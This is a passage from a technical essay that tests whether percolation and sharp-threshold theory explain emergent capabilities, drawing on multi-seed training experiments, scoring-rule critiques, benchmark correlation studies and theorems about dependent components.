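The artificial language has a simple grammar, 900 entities (nouns) and 18,000 properties that can describe them. Lubana and colleagues divided both evenly into 10 classes, and a sentence may describe an entity only with properties from its own class. In English, humans might form one class, since they can be stoic but cannot ring like a telephone. Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so it allows 162,000 pairs. During training, each entity appears with only 15% of the properties in its class, picked uniformly at random. A network that has learned the classes can also accept the other 85%, even though those pairs were absent from its training data.

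Lubana and colleagues trained tiny two-layer transformers and averaged their results over three seeds. Each training step used 128 sentences that almost never repeated earlier ones, so the number of steps directly measures the amount of data. In 80% of the examples, the network had to produce a valid sentence of its own. In the rest, it had to unscramble a shuffled sentence or build one around given words.

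Learning went through three phases. Within about 100 steps the networks began to write grammatical sentences. At around 1,000 steps, just as grammaticality peaked for the first time, they went from almost never to almost always choosing subjects and objects that fit the verb. Shortly afterwards they got better at unscrambling and building sentences, but only sentences that don't depend on descriptions. The share of valid descriptions stayed slightly above the 10% that guessing achieves with ten classes until around 10,000 steps. It then climbed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps and reached 30–35%.

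Lubana and colleagues estimate that a network that had only memorised pairs would score about 15% at the start of the third phase, and 20% at best. They conclude that the networks were inferring pairs they had not seen. This does not fully follow, because a network that writes its own sentences could in principle score well by using only memorised pairs. A separate test is more convincing. The trained networks assigned almost the same likelihood to sentences with any valid pair as to sentences with pairs from the training data, and a much lower likelihood to sentences with properties from the wrong class.

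### Where percolation puts the threshold

To explain the third phase, Lubana and colleagues treat each class as a graph with two kinds of points, entities and properties. A training sentence that pairs an entity with a property links them in the graph. They propose that the network can infer an unseen pair once a path of links connects its two members. For example, if "man" and "lawyer" share one property, the other properties of "man" become plausible for "lawyer".

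In such a graph a giant component forms when the share of linked pairs passes

1/√(|E||K|),

where |E| is the number of entities and |K| the number of properties. For one class this is 1/√(90 × 1,800), or about 402 of the 162,000 pairs. An entity then has 4.5 links on average and a property 0.22, and the threshold lies where the product of these two averages equals 1.

Past the threshold, the component grows continuously, as it does in the one-type graph of skills. If x is the share of entities in the component and y the share of properties, then x = 1 − exp(−ay) and y = 1 − exp(−bx), where a and b are the average numbers of links per entity and per property. These equations are exact only for very large graphs. The table gives their solutions for one class.

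| Pairs linked | Multiple of the threshold | Entities in the component | Properties in the component | Pairs the network could infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 443 | 1.1 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 805 | 2 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 2,012 | 5 | over 99% | 67% | 67% |
| 4,025 | 10 | over 99% | 89% | 89% |

Even if the theory is exactly right, the capability should improve gradually, starting at a definite point and becoming reliable only with several times as much data. The measured improvement was slower still. Lubana and colleagues point out that the theory assumes unlimited steps of inference along the links, and that accuracy need not be proportional to the size of the component.

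The theory also does not predict how many training steps it takes to reach the threshold. About a quarter of the sentences, or 32 per step, describe an entity. The ten classes together need about 4,025 links to reach the threshold, so if one appearance of a pair were enough to create a link, they would reach it after about 126 steps. The third phase began at around 10,000 steps, roughly 80 times as many. By then, nearly three quarters of all the pairs that occur in training had appeared.

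Repetition could account for the delay. In their estimate for memorisation, Lubana and colleagues assume that a network must see a pair at least four times to retain it. Applying the same assumption to the links moves the threshold to about 7,300 steps, close to where the third phase began. But doing so also changes the prediction they set out to test.

### How the transition moves

If each new sentence adds a link and the number of entities stays the same, the number of steps needed to reach the threshold should grow as √|K|, where |K| is the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on 16 versions of the language, with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties. The largest version has 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so the transition should come after 1.6 times as many steps.

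They tested this by dividing the number of steps by a power of |K|, the number of descriptive properties, and finding the power that best aligned the curves for the different languages. For valid descriptions the best power was 0.5, as predicted, and it remained 0.5 when they doubled the number of entities or reduced the number of classes to two. The curves for grammar and for choosing words that fit a verb did not shift as |K| changed, which makes sense because neither depends on |K|.

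If each pair had to be seen four times, the predicted power would rise to about 0.85, and the transition would come 2.3 times later across the sweep instead of 1.6 times. One set of curves, showing the average probability that the networks gave to valid properties, lined up best with a power between 0.5 and 1. Lubana and colleagues settle on 0.5 because it aligned the start of the rise better, but they judged this from plots over a fairly narrow range of sizes. The simple version of the theory therefore correctly predicts how the transition shifts with size but is badly wrong about where it occurs. Requiring repeated sightings roughly corrects the predicted location, but the predicted shift then fits less well.

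Unscrambling followed a different pattern altogether.

| Measure | 900 entities, 10 classes | 1,800 entities, 10 classes | 900 entities, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid descriptions in the network's own sentences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank of valid properties while unscrambling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling accuracy | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Likelihood of the correct unscrambled sentence | 2 | 2 | 2 |

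A second method, which fitted two straight lines to each accuracy curve and recorded where they met, gave a power of 1.4 for unscrambling in the original setting. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for these larger powers, but they suspect an interaction with other mechanisms that the network has to learn. Something other than percolation must be limiting the networks here. The number of pairs in the language grows only in proportion to |K|, so even a network that had to learn every pair separately would show a power of about 1.

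Percolation thus correctly predicts how one capability moves but fails for another that draws on the same knowledge. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because Lubana and colleagues generated data with uniformly random links and interchangeable class members. The experiment tests whether a transformer trained on such data behaves like the graph, not whether the facts and skills in ordinary text form such a graph. Lubana and colleagues leave naturalistic settings to future work.

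The curves for different languages coincide when each is rescaled by the location of its transition, so the range over which the score climbs grows in proportion to that location. Relative to its location, the transition is no sharper in larger languages, which is how a coarse threshold behaves. However, these curves show scores averaged over three seeds, not success rates.

### Hundreds of seeds at each size

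Measuring a success-rate curve takes many more runs. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch, using 250 seeds per size for the counting task and 200 for addition. With 200 runs, one can estimate the success rate to within about seven percentage points.

In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and writes every number from one to the other. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, the network writes the answer starting from the units digit, and a label on each digit marks its position. It trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on numbers of 40. Both tests measure whether the network has learned a procedure that works on longer inputs than it saw in training.

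For addition, Zhao and colleagues varied width and depth separately. Width is the number of attention heads (the units that compare words) per layer, and each head added 64 to the length of the network's vectors. They tried 1 to 12 heads with six layers, and 1 to 12 layers with eight heads. They considered a run successful if the network answered more than 20% of the test questions exactly. The pass mark for the counting task was 50%.

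Most runs scored either near zero or well, with few in between, so the exact pass mark is fairly unimportant. This split also explains why training only one network per size can mislead. The most common score jumps from very low to very high at the size where successes begin to outnumber failures, and a single run will probably score close to the most common score. But the share of runs that succeed rises gradually with size, and so does the average score of those runs.

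Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two seeds from the counting task. Across the tested network sizes, the scores for seed 93 jump, while those for seed 205 climb nearly in a straight line. They chose these two from 250 using standard measures of jumpiness and linearity, so neither is typical. The same seed number also produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

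Training one network at each size can produce a clean jump even when the success rate rises very gradually. Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing sizes. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance that the results will switch exactly once, from failure to success. There is a 2% chance that all five runs will have the same outcome, and a 41% chance that a larger network will fail after a smaller one has succeeded. A single clean jump is therefore weak evidence of a narrow threshold window. Reversals are more informative, since they should be rare if the window is narrow compared with the gaps between sizes.

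### How wide is the window?

The table lists the sizes and data mixtures at which the outcomes split. It includes an experiment, described in the next subsection, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Task | What varied | All or most runs fail | Outcomes split | Few or no runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 6 layers | Heads per layer | 1 | From 2, most clearly at 4 and 8 | Not reached at 12 |
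| Addition, 8 heads | Layers | 1 | From 2 or 3, clearly at 4 | Not reached at 12 |
| Counting, fixed width | Layers | 1 | 2 (25% fail) | The deepest networks |
| MMLU, smaller model | Share of MMLU text in the data | 5% | 10% | Above 20% |

For addition, Zhao and colleagues report that successful runs suddenly appear at three layers, but they also list two layers among the most clearly split cases.

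Addition seems to have a wide window. The split is already clear at 4 heads, so the point at which 5% of runs succeed must lie at or below that width. There is still a cluster of failures at 12 heads, and if it contains more than 5% of the runs, the window covers at least a threefold range of width. Because the number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of width, the range of parameters is at least ninefold. By comparison, a random graph on 1,000 points crosses the window for connectivity when its number of edges grows only 1.7 times.

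The results for counting are less informative. No one-layer network passed the test, whatever its width, although all of them were nearly perfect on sequences of the length they had trained on. With two layers, 75% passed. Most of the increase in the success rate therefore occurs between one layer and two, and because networks have a whole number of layers, varying the depth cannot measure the width of this transition.

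The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' finding that the split is abrupt. They measured how far the distribution of scores at each size would have to move to match the distribution at the largest size. For addition, the largest change came early, when the scores went from a single cluster of failures to clusters at both extremes rather than rising together. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which this happens as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, stresses that this minimum is well below the size at which most seeds succeed.

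A minimum capacity is plausible, since a network may be too small to hold a procedure. But going from 1 head to 2 doubles the width and roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer, so "abrupt" here means somewhere within a fourfold range of parameters per layer. Moreover, the abrupt change is the appearance of a second cluster, which is compatible with a share of successful runs that starts at a few per cent and approaches 100% slowly. The giant component in percolation also has a definite onset and grows gradually, but that resemblance alone is not evidence that percolation is taking place in these networks.

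Depth also seems mainly to change the chance of success, while width mainly improves the scores of the networks that succeed (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, an early workshop version of the work). If so, a deeper network and a wider one with the same number of parameters can have different chances of acquiring a capability, so no single curve relates success rate to parameter count.

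### Wider networks that fail more often

In the counting task, when Zhao and colleagues widened the networks while keeping the depth at four layers, the average score first fell and then recovered, forming a U-shaped curve. The average among successful runs rose throughout, but the share of runs that succeeded fell and recovered only at larger widths.

A success share that falls as width increases rules out one natural way of applying the theorems, which treats the capability as a monotone property and assumes that p increases with width. Keeping the framework would require accepting either that widening a network can lower p or that the added components can destroy the capability. A window from 5% to 95% is also ambiguous if the success share can cross the same level more than once.

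Zhao and colleagues attribute such curves to competition between different solutions to the task. The training settings may also contribute, because the researchers used the same settings for networks of different sizes, and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that suits a narrow network often suits a wide one less well. If so, the dip would reflect how the researchers trained the wider networks rather than what those networks can learn. Under either explanation, "scale" in a success-rate curve has to mean the complete training recipe and not just the parameter count.

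### Language models with a new last layer

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba. They replaced the parameters in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on a mixture of English news and MMLU practice questions. Each new set of random parameters counts as a seed.

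When the networks had 0.5 billion parameters and MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 20 runs scored close to zero. Guessing would score 25%, but these networks scored lower because they did not answer with one of the available options. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one that still failed in this way and one that scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 20 runs beat the guessing rate. If fewer than one run in twenty succeeded at 5%, the threshold window spans at most about a fourfold range of MMLU data, and it may be much narrower.

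Twenty runs are too few to locate the upper end precisely. Even if the true success rate were only 87%, all 20 would succeed about 6% of the time. It takes 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is above 95%, and nobody can train a frontier model 59 times. The later experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 80 runs per mixture according to the main text, though an appendix gives 20.

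With 10% MMLU questions in the training mix, every run of the larger model beat the guessing rate, while only some runs of the smaller model did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to model size. But they trained the smaller model for two passes over the data and the larger one for five, so the extra training could also explain it.

The shortcut also limits what the experiment can show about training from scratch. All runs shared nearly all of their starting parameters, and with them the model's knowledge of the world, so the capability tested was mostly answering in the required format. The original 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 39.5% on MMLU before its last layer was removed, and the retrained versions did not fully regain that score. Zhao and colleagues call for tests of whether other emergent benchmarks split in the same way when models train from scratch.

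The 2026 version adds a task in English grammar, with 80 seeds. The network turns statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit every question in the training data. One moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On such sentences, a network that follows the main-clause rule scores close to 100%, and one that follows the first-auxiliary rule scores close to zero.

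Zhao and colleagues also varied the mixture of sentence structures in a second part of the training data, where the network only had to copy statements. Different seeds again produced both smooth and sudden trends. It makes sense that outcomes on the grammar task would form two clusters, because the training data fits two complete rules and a network that mostly follows one of them ends up near an extreme.

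### Jumps made by scoring rules

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo gave an older explanation for sudden capabilities in their 2023 paper *Are emergent abilities of Large Language Models a mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps reported at the time came from how researchers scored the answers. The ten-step question described earlier is an example. If all 20 tokens of an answer must be right, a per-token accuracy of 0.80 gives a score of 1%, 0.95 gives 36%, and 0.99 gives 82%.

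Stanford lecture slides on emergent abilities (2026) summarise the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that jumps in arithmetic performance would appear when they scored exact answers and disappear when they used token edit distance, which gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. They also deliberately created a jump by scoring image-compressing networks with a discontinuous measure.

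Even this effect produces only a coarse threshold, however long the answer, if error rates fall as a power law in compute. For the score on 20-token answers to rise from 5% to 95%, the error rate per token has to fall from 13.9% to 0.26%, a factor of 54. For longer answers the factor approaches 58, the same as for the property of having at least one edge, because an answer is right if it contains no errors, just as a graph lacks that property if it contains no edges. The score seems to rise suddenly mainly because it changes so little at first. Reducing the error rate from 50% to 20% raises the score only from 0.0001% to 1%.

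One reply is that a smooth alternative measure can hide a change if it ignores the structure of the task, just as a strict measure can exaggerate one. Lubana and colleagues give the example of a network that has to add 10 and 11. Token edit distance rates the answers 22 and 11 as equally good, since each has one digit that is off by one, but 22 misses the sum by 1 and 11 misses it by 10. In their own experiment, per-token accuracy in unscrambling also changed suddenly. The Stanford slides raise a more practical doubt about whether the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token accuracy, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

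Zhao and colleagues respond more directly to the concern that an exact-match score could in principle create their two clusters out of a single one. With 60 tokens to get right, networks with per-token accuracies from 95% to 99.9% would have exact-match scores from 5% to 94%. They therefore took the token in each test answer to which the network had given the lowest probability relative to the others, and averaged the loss on these tokens over all answers. This measure has no pass-fail threshold and changes smoothly as the network improves.

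When measured by loss instead of accuracy, the addition networks still formed two clusters. For counting, the failures were more spread out, though at two layers they still formed a visible peak. In the MMLU experiment, the loss showed clusters among the low scorers that were not visible in accuracy. The difference between successful and unsuccessful networks is therefore not a product of the scoring rule.

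These results only partly conflict with the account by Schaeffer and colleagues. They wrote about score curves, where a strict scoring rule can make gradual progress look sudden, and Zhao and colleagues also found no jump in the average over seeds. The two accounts differ about individual networks. If scoring rules fully explained the jump, a network just below it would be nearly as good as one just above it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, two networks of the same size can differ greatly because one has learned the procedure and the other has not.

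### Sigmoid fits

*Phase-Transitional Scaling* (2025) claims more broadly that certain emergent abilities of language models are phase transitions. It describes each ability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve defined by its location and steepness, and reports that this form held in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 capabilities. Data complexity accounted for 89% of the variation in location, and training dynamics accounted for 76% of the variation in steepness.

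Sigmoid curves are useful summaries, but they can't identify a sharp threshold, because a sigmoid can have any width. Suppose the success share is

1/(1 + (T/s)^g),

where s is the scale, T its value at 50% and g the steepness. Going from 5% to 95% takes a 19-fold increase in scale if g = 2, a 3.2-fold increase if g = 5, and a 1.34-fold increase if g = 20. All three are perfect sigmoids.

A good sigmoid fit is not evidence of a sharp threshold, because coarse thresholds also produce curves that are close to sigmoids. For example, the appearance of a triangle in a random graph has a coarse threshold, but when the probability that the graph contains a triangle is plotted against the logarithm of the average number of edges per point, a sigmoid explains about 99% of the variance.

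The other results in *Phase-Transitional Scaling* have similar limits. It reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto a single curve that explains 94% of the variance. But sigmoids will collapse automatically if each is first shifted by its own location and rescaled by its own steepness. The paper also reports predictions four times as accurate as those of a power law. But a score can't exceed 100% and a rising power law has no ceiling, so almost any curve that levels off should predict scores near 100% more accurately.

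*Phase-Transitional Scaling* offers three theoretical interpretations of the sigmoid: percolation; mean-field theory, which replaces the interactions among many parts with their average; and random noise in training that pushes a network over a barrier. These different mechanisms are all compatible with the curve, which is a reason not to infer any of them from its shape. Testing whether a capability's threshold window narrows as the number of components grows would require versions of the same task with more and more components, such as addition with longer and longer numbers, and a success-rate curve from many seeds for each version. If g kept rising as the number of components grew, that would be evidence for a sharp threshold.

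## Independence: skills that are learned together

Sharp threshold theorems usually assume a product measure, which is also the main setting of Perkins's survey. In a product measure the components are independent, so knowing the states of some doesn't change the probabilities for the rest. Skills in a trained network are unlikely to be independent, because some are learned from the same texts, some are prerequisites for others, and all the skills in one run have the same training data, optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and seed.

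The effect of dependence varies with how many components it links. Suppose a network has a capability if at least half of its N components are on, and each is on with probability p. If the components are independent, the share that are on varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). With a million components, the share is within about 0.1 percentage points of p in 95% of runs. The threshold is sharp because the random variations in individual components mostly cancel out.

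Now let every pair of components have correlation ρ. The variance of the share becomes

p(1 − p) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The second term vanishes as N grows, but the first stays. With ρ = 0.04, the average of a million components varies as much as the average of 25 independent ones. If each component instead correlates with only 100 others, again at 0.04, the variance is about five times its value under independence but still shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Local dependence therefore matters fairly little, but even a faint correlation between all pairs keeps the random variation from averaging out.

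### Shared texts and prerequisites

A text that uses six skills links all 15 pairs at once. Links form this way in Liao and colleagues' skill graph, and this is one reason to doubt Nayak and Varshney's claim that their own skill graph is equivalent to G(n,p), where each pair is linked independently. Suppose every text uses six random skills and each skill occurs in three texts on average. Two skills that are both linked to a third are then linked to each other about 21% of the time, compared with 0.15% in G(n,p) with 10,000 skills and the same number of links.

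This clustering slows the growth of the giant component. Let λ be the average number of texts per skill, so that the mean degree is about 5λ. A skill lies outside the component if none of its texts contains a member, which gives

γ = 1 − exp(−λ(1 − (1 − γ)⁵)),

where γ is again the share of skills in the component. The component still appears at a mean degree of 1, but the table shows how far it then lags behind the one in G(n,p).

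| Mean degree | γ with independent links | γ with six-skill texts | Five-skill accuracy, independent links | Five-skill accuracy, six-skill texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 16% | 7% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 80% | 27% | 32% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 99% | 63% | 97% | 10% |
| 15 | over 99.99% | 95% | over 99.99% | 77% |

Each text supplies 15 links among six skills, but five are enough to connect them, so most of the links are redundant. For a task that needs five particular skills, the mean degree must rise 5.6-fold to lift accuracy from 5% to 95%, compared with 3.2-fold when the links are independent.

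The theorems can still apply when the links are clustered. The links depend on one another, but the texts are drawn independently, and adding a text never removes a link. Treating the possible texts, rather than the links, as the components restores a product measure. The same approach works for other kinds of dependence as long as there are many independent sources and each has little effect.

Prerequisites can be worse, because many skills may depend on a single one. Suppose 90% of runs learn basic arithmetic, 1,000 advanced skills require it, and a run that learns arithmetic has an independent 80% chance of learning each advanced skill. Each advanced skill then appears in 72% of runs, and any two have a correlation of 0.29. But a tenth of the runs have none of the advanced skills and the rest have about 80% of them, so hardly any run has close to 72%. Increasing the number of advanced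 skills to a million would not change that.

Mayee Chen and colleagues found that real training data has at least a mild form of this structure. In *Skill-it!* (2023), they fine-tuned a language model on written tasks, choosing data from related skills as well as the target skill. This reduced the loss on the target skill by 13.6% compared with training on that skill alone. So learning some skills helps with learning others, although the experiment doesn't show that any skill is impossible to learn without the related ones.

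### Correlations between models

Most of the evidence on correlated skills comes from the benchmark scores of many models. The usual methods are principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models, and factor analysis, which estimates a few hidden abilities that could explain the scores.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to programming. The first principal component of these scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on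 ten benchmarks.

The newest of these analyses, Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026), uses a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot of 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, whereas it would have explained little more than a twelfth if the benchmarks were unrelated. This analysis and the one that found 75% both took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so the newer result is only partly independent confirmation.

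Zhu also compared a single average with three factors as predictors of a held-out benchmark of paid or agentic work. With a linear method, the average of the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. Skills therefore vary largely together across models, with a modest amount of structure that a single average does not capture.

Scale is the obvious candidate to explain why these skills are correlated. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a model family, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such analyses mostly reflects model size. According to Zhu's summary of that work, removing the fitted effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

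Parameter counts for the newest models are mostly unpublished, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop is wide, from −5 to 33 percentage points.

A correlation produced by scale is not a problem for threshold theorems, because the skills can still be independent at a given p. For example, suppose two skills are independent among networks of the same size, and each has a success rate of 10% in small networks and 90% in large ones. In a sample that is half small and half large, their correlation is 0.64, because the large networks tend to have both skills and the small ones neither. The correlation of 0.48 that remained in Kearns's data is more suggestive of dependence, but those models also differed in training data and methods, which may explain some of it.

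### Correlations between seeds

The relevant test for the theorems is whether, among networks of the same size that differ only in their seeds, those with one skill are more likely to have another. Differences in training data or optimiser cannot make skills correlated in this comparison, because both are the same for every seed. They could if the runs came from different laboratories, so the width of the window depends partly on which runs one compares.

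The addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues are partial evidence that networks learn some skills together. At many network sizes, most runs either failed almost every test question or did well. If the seed had affected success on each question independently, every run of a given size would have scored close to the average for that size. If half the runs answer nothing correctly and the other half answer 80% of the questions correctly, success on any two questions has a correlation of 0.67 across runs. The networks were acquiring a procedure, and success on the questions depended on whether they had acquired it.

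This dependence is within a single capability. Zhao and colleagues trained separate networks for addition and counting, so their results cannot show whether a random seed that works well for one skill tends to work well for others.

Oskar van der Wal and colleagues came closer to testing that in *PolyPythias* (2025), which compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent from seed to seed, apart from some outlier runs. Ten runs are far too few to measure the correlation between two skills, since an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with true values from about −0.63 to 0.63. But they are enough to estimate how much an average over many skills varies across seeds, to within about a factor of two. For a capability that depends on many components, this variation matters more than any single correlation.

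Leshem Choshen and colleagues found in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2022) that models with different starting parameters, architectures and training data learn grammatical phenomena in a similar order. This can happen without dependence, because if one phenomenon is easier than another, models will learn it first in nearly every run even when neither affects the other. A common order does show that components don't all have the same probability p, which is a separate departure from G(n,p).

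Ziming Liu and colleagues described a stronger link in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). They observed a "domino effect", in which some skills start to improve just after others have been learned. They reproduced it with simplified models, including one in which skills compete for a limited resource and a still simpler one in which skills are learned one after another.

Skills learned in sequence, each depending on the one before, can still have a sharp threshold. Suppose each skill takes one unit of training time on average, with an independent standard deviation of half a unit. The hundredth skill is then finished after 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the width of its window is 16% of its location. For the ten-thousandth skill, the width falls to 1.6%. The window narrows because the delays are independent and their variations mostly cancel, even though the skills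 depend heavily on one another. If whole runs also differ in speed by 10%, however, the window never becomes narrower than about a third of its location.

### A single error shared by the whole run

The same thing happens in a simpler setting with no sequence at all. Let a property have an exact threshold at 0.5, so that it always holds when p is above 0.5 and never when p is below. Scale sets a value s, and each run has an effective p equal to s plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. All the components in the run share this error. The probability of success is

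Φ((s − 0.5)/0.1),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 5% at s = 0.336 and 95% at s = 0.664. The window therefore runs from about 0.34 to 0.66, however many components the network has.

To see how this changes with size, replace the exact threshold with the requirement that at least half of N components be on.

| Components | Window width, independent | Window width, with the shared error |
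|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.33 |

At s = 0.5, a shared error of this size gives any two components a correlation of 0.04. An experimenter testing one pair of skills would need about 2,400 runs for an even chance of detecting it. A correlation this hard to detect can make the window 200 times as wide as the theorem for independent components implies.

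Networks might still have sharp thresholds if the shared error shrinks with scale, for example because larger runs are more reproducible. The window would then narrow at the rate at which training becomes more reproducible, and no threshold theorem predicts that rate. If p varies between runs by even 10% of its own value, that alone spreads the window over a 1.39-fold range, which is wider than the 1.32-fold window for connectivity among a million points with no shared error.

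### Threshold theorems without independence

Mathematicians have proved sharp thresholds for some systems whose components are dependent. In *Influence and sharp-threshold theorems for monotonic measures*, Graham and Grimmett (2005) replaced independence with the condition that the probability that a component is on, given the state of all the others, never falls when more of the others are on. They call a probability distribution that meets this condition monotonic. This condition concerns the dependence between components and is separate from the monotonicity of the property. Every combination of components must also have positive probability.

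Their proof uses a version of the trick with texts. It builds the dependent components one at a time from independent random numbers. Under the condition, raising one of these numbers never switches a component off, so the older theorem on influences applies to the random numbers. For a monotone property with the usual symmetry, the logarithm of N again appears in the slope of the probability curve.

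The definition of influence had to change. A component's influence is now the difference between the property's probability when the component is on and its probability when the component is off, rather than the chance that switching the component changes the outcome. One example shows how much these two quantities can differ. Each run sets p to 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, then turns each of N components on independently with probability p. The property is that more than half of the components are on.

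For large N, switching one component almost never changes the outcome, so the original influence is practically zero. The new influence is about 1/3, because a component being on is evidence that the run drew the higher p. It is easy to make a similar mistake with skills, because a skill can predict a capability very well without contributing anything to it.

The theorem also requires that raising the input multiply each component's odds of being on, given the state of all the others, by the same factor. Under this rule the two-valued example has a sharp threshold, with a window about 4.4/N wide for N components. With 10,000 components the window is 0.0004 wide, compared with 0.016 for independent components. Runs with the higher p have many more components on, so even a slight bias towards components being on shifts nearly all runs to the higher p.

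The components in the shared-error example also satisfy the monotonic condition, yet their window never narrows. In a large network, a run's effective p can be inferred almost exactly from all the components but one, so raising s hardly changes the odds of the remaining component given the others. It only makes runs with a high p more common. Applying the theorem to skills therefore requires showing both that skills support one another and that scale acts on each skill separately, and no experiment has tested whether scale acts this way.

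Whether skills support one another is uncertain. Prerequisites and shared texts suggest that they do, because learning one skill makes some others easier to learn. But skills that compete for limited capacity can hinder one another, and so can alternative solutions to the same task. In the question-forming task described earlier, a network cannot follow both the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule on a sentence where the two give different answers. Strict prerequisites violate the other requirement, that every combination be possible. Giving the forbidden combinations a tiny probability would formally satisfy this requirement, but the guaranteed slope becomes weak if any component is almost always on or almost always off.

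A later theorem removes the need for symmetry. Graham and Grimmett (2009), in *Sharp thresholds for the random-cluster and Ising models*, showed that the slope is at least proportional to

μ(1 − μ) · log(1/(2m)),

where μ is the property's current probability and m is the largest influence of any component, in their sense. The threshold is sharp if m tends to zero while the other factors in the bound stay under control. A factor shared by the whole run keeps m large. With m = 1/3, the logarithm is 0.41 at any N, and the guarantee never improves.

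Both theorems apply to the random-cluster model, a standard model of dependent links. It multiplies the usual probability of a graph by q for every separate cluster, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With q = 1, the links are independent. With q = 2 and p = 0.5, a link has a 50% chance of being present if its two ends are already connected another way, and a 33% chance otherwise. The model satisfies the monotonic condition whenever q is at least 1, and the dependence then lowers the guaranteed slope by at most a factor of q. The condition fails when q is below 1 and the underlying graph contains a loop.

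Duminil-Copin, Raoufi and Tassion (2017), in *Sharp phase transition for the random-cluster and Potts models via decision trees*, proved that this model has a sharp transition on infinite lattices for every q ≥ 1. They use "sharp" in a different sense, meaning that below the critical point, the chance of a connection from one point to distance n falls exponentially with n. This does not by itself give the width of the threshold window in a finite system.

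Their method may be more useful for skills than their result, because it needs no symmetry. It uses procedures that check components one at a time until the outcome is certain. If one such procedure checks each component in at most 1% of cases, the covariances between the components and the outcome add up to at least 100μ(1 − μ). Graham and Grimmett's formula then gives a steep slope. The components must again form a monotonic distribution, and the input must act on each one separately.

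### Dependence that makes transitions more abrupt

In the random-cluster model, stronger dependence can change the kind of transition. On the square lattice, the infinite cluster appears continuously if q is below 4 and with a jump if q is above 4. Graham and Grimmett reported this as a widely held belief, and other mathematicians have since proved it. Combined with the expected behaviour at the critical point, Graham and Grimmett's theorem would put the window for a path across a square of side k at order 1/log k when q is below 4 and order 1/k when q is above 4.

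Mutual support can produce a jump even when the links are independent. The 3-core of a graph is what remains after repeatedly removing every point with fewer than three remaining neighbours. Boris Pittel, Joel Spencer and Nicholas Wormald proved in 1996 that a large 3-core appears in G(n,p) at a mean degree of about 3.35, and that it immediately contains about 27% of the points. The ordinary giant component, by contrast, starts from a share of zero. A network in which each skill needed the support of three others to work would behave similarly to the 3-core.

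Interdependent networks have an even larger jump. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied them in 2010 to explain blackouts in which power stations and the communication network that controls them cause each other to fail. A point survives only if it and its partner in the other network both belong to their network's giant component. For two random graphs of equal density, the share of surviving points jumps from zero to 51% at a mean degree of 2.46. The same group later found that the transition becomes continuous if a small enough fraction of the points need partners. Nobody has measured how many skills are useless without a partner, so skills could have either kind of transition.

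Simulations alone can mislead us about such jumps. In 2009, Dimitris Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer studied a process that draws two random candidate links at each step and keeps the one that joins the two clusters with the smaller product of sizes. This delays the giant component, which then grew so fast in their simulations that the transition looked discontinuous. The phenomenon became known as explosive percolation. Oliver Riordan and Lutz Warnke proved in 2011 that the transition is continuous for this rule and for any other that chooses among a fixed number of random candidates.

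The growth is continuous but very steep. For a closely related rule, Rui da Costa and colleagues calculated that the component's share grows roughly as the eighteenth root of the distance past the threshold. At a distance of one millionth, that root is 0.46, so a simulation or a series of training runs would need extremely fine steps to distinguish such a transition from a jump.

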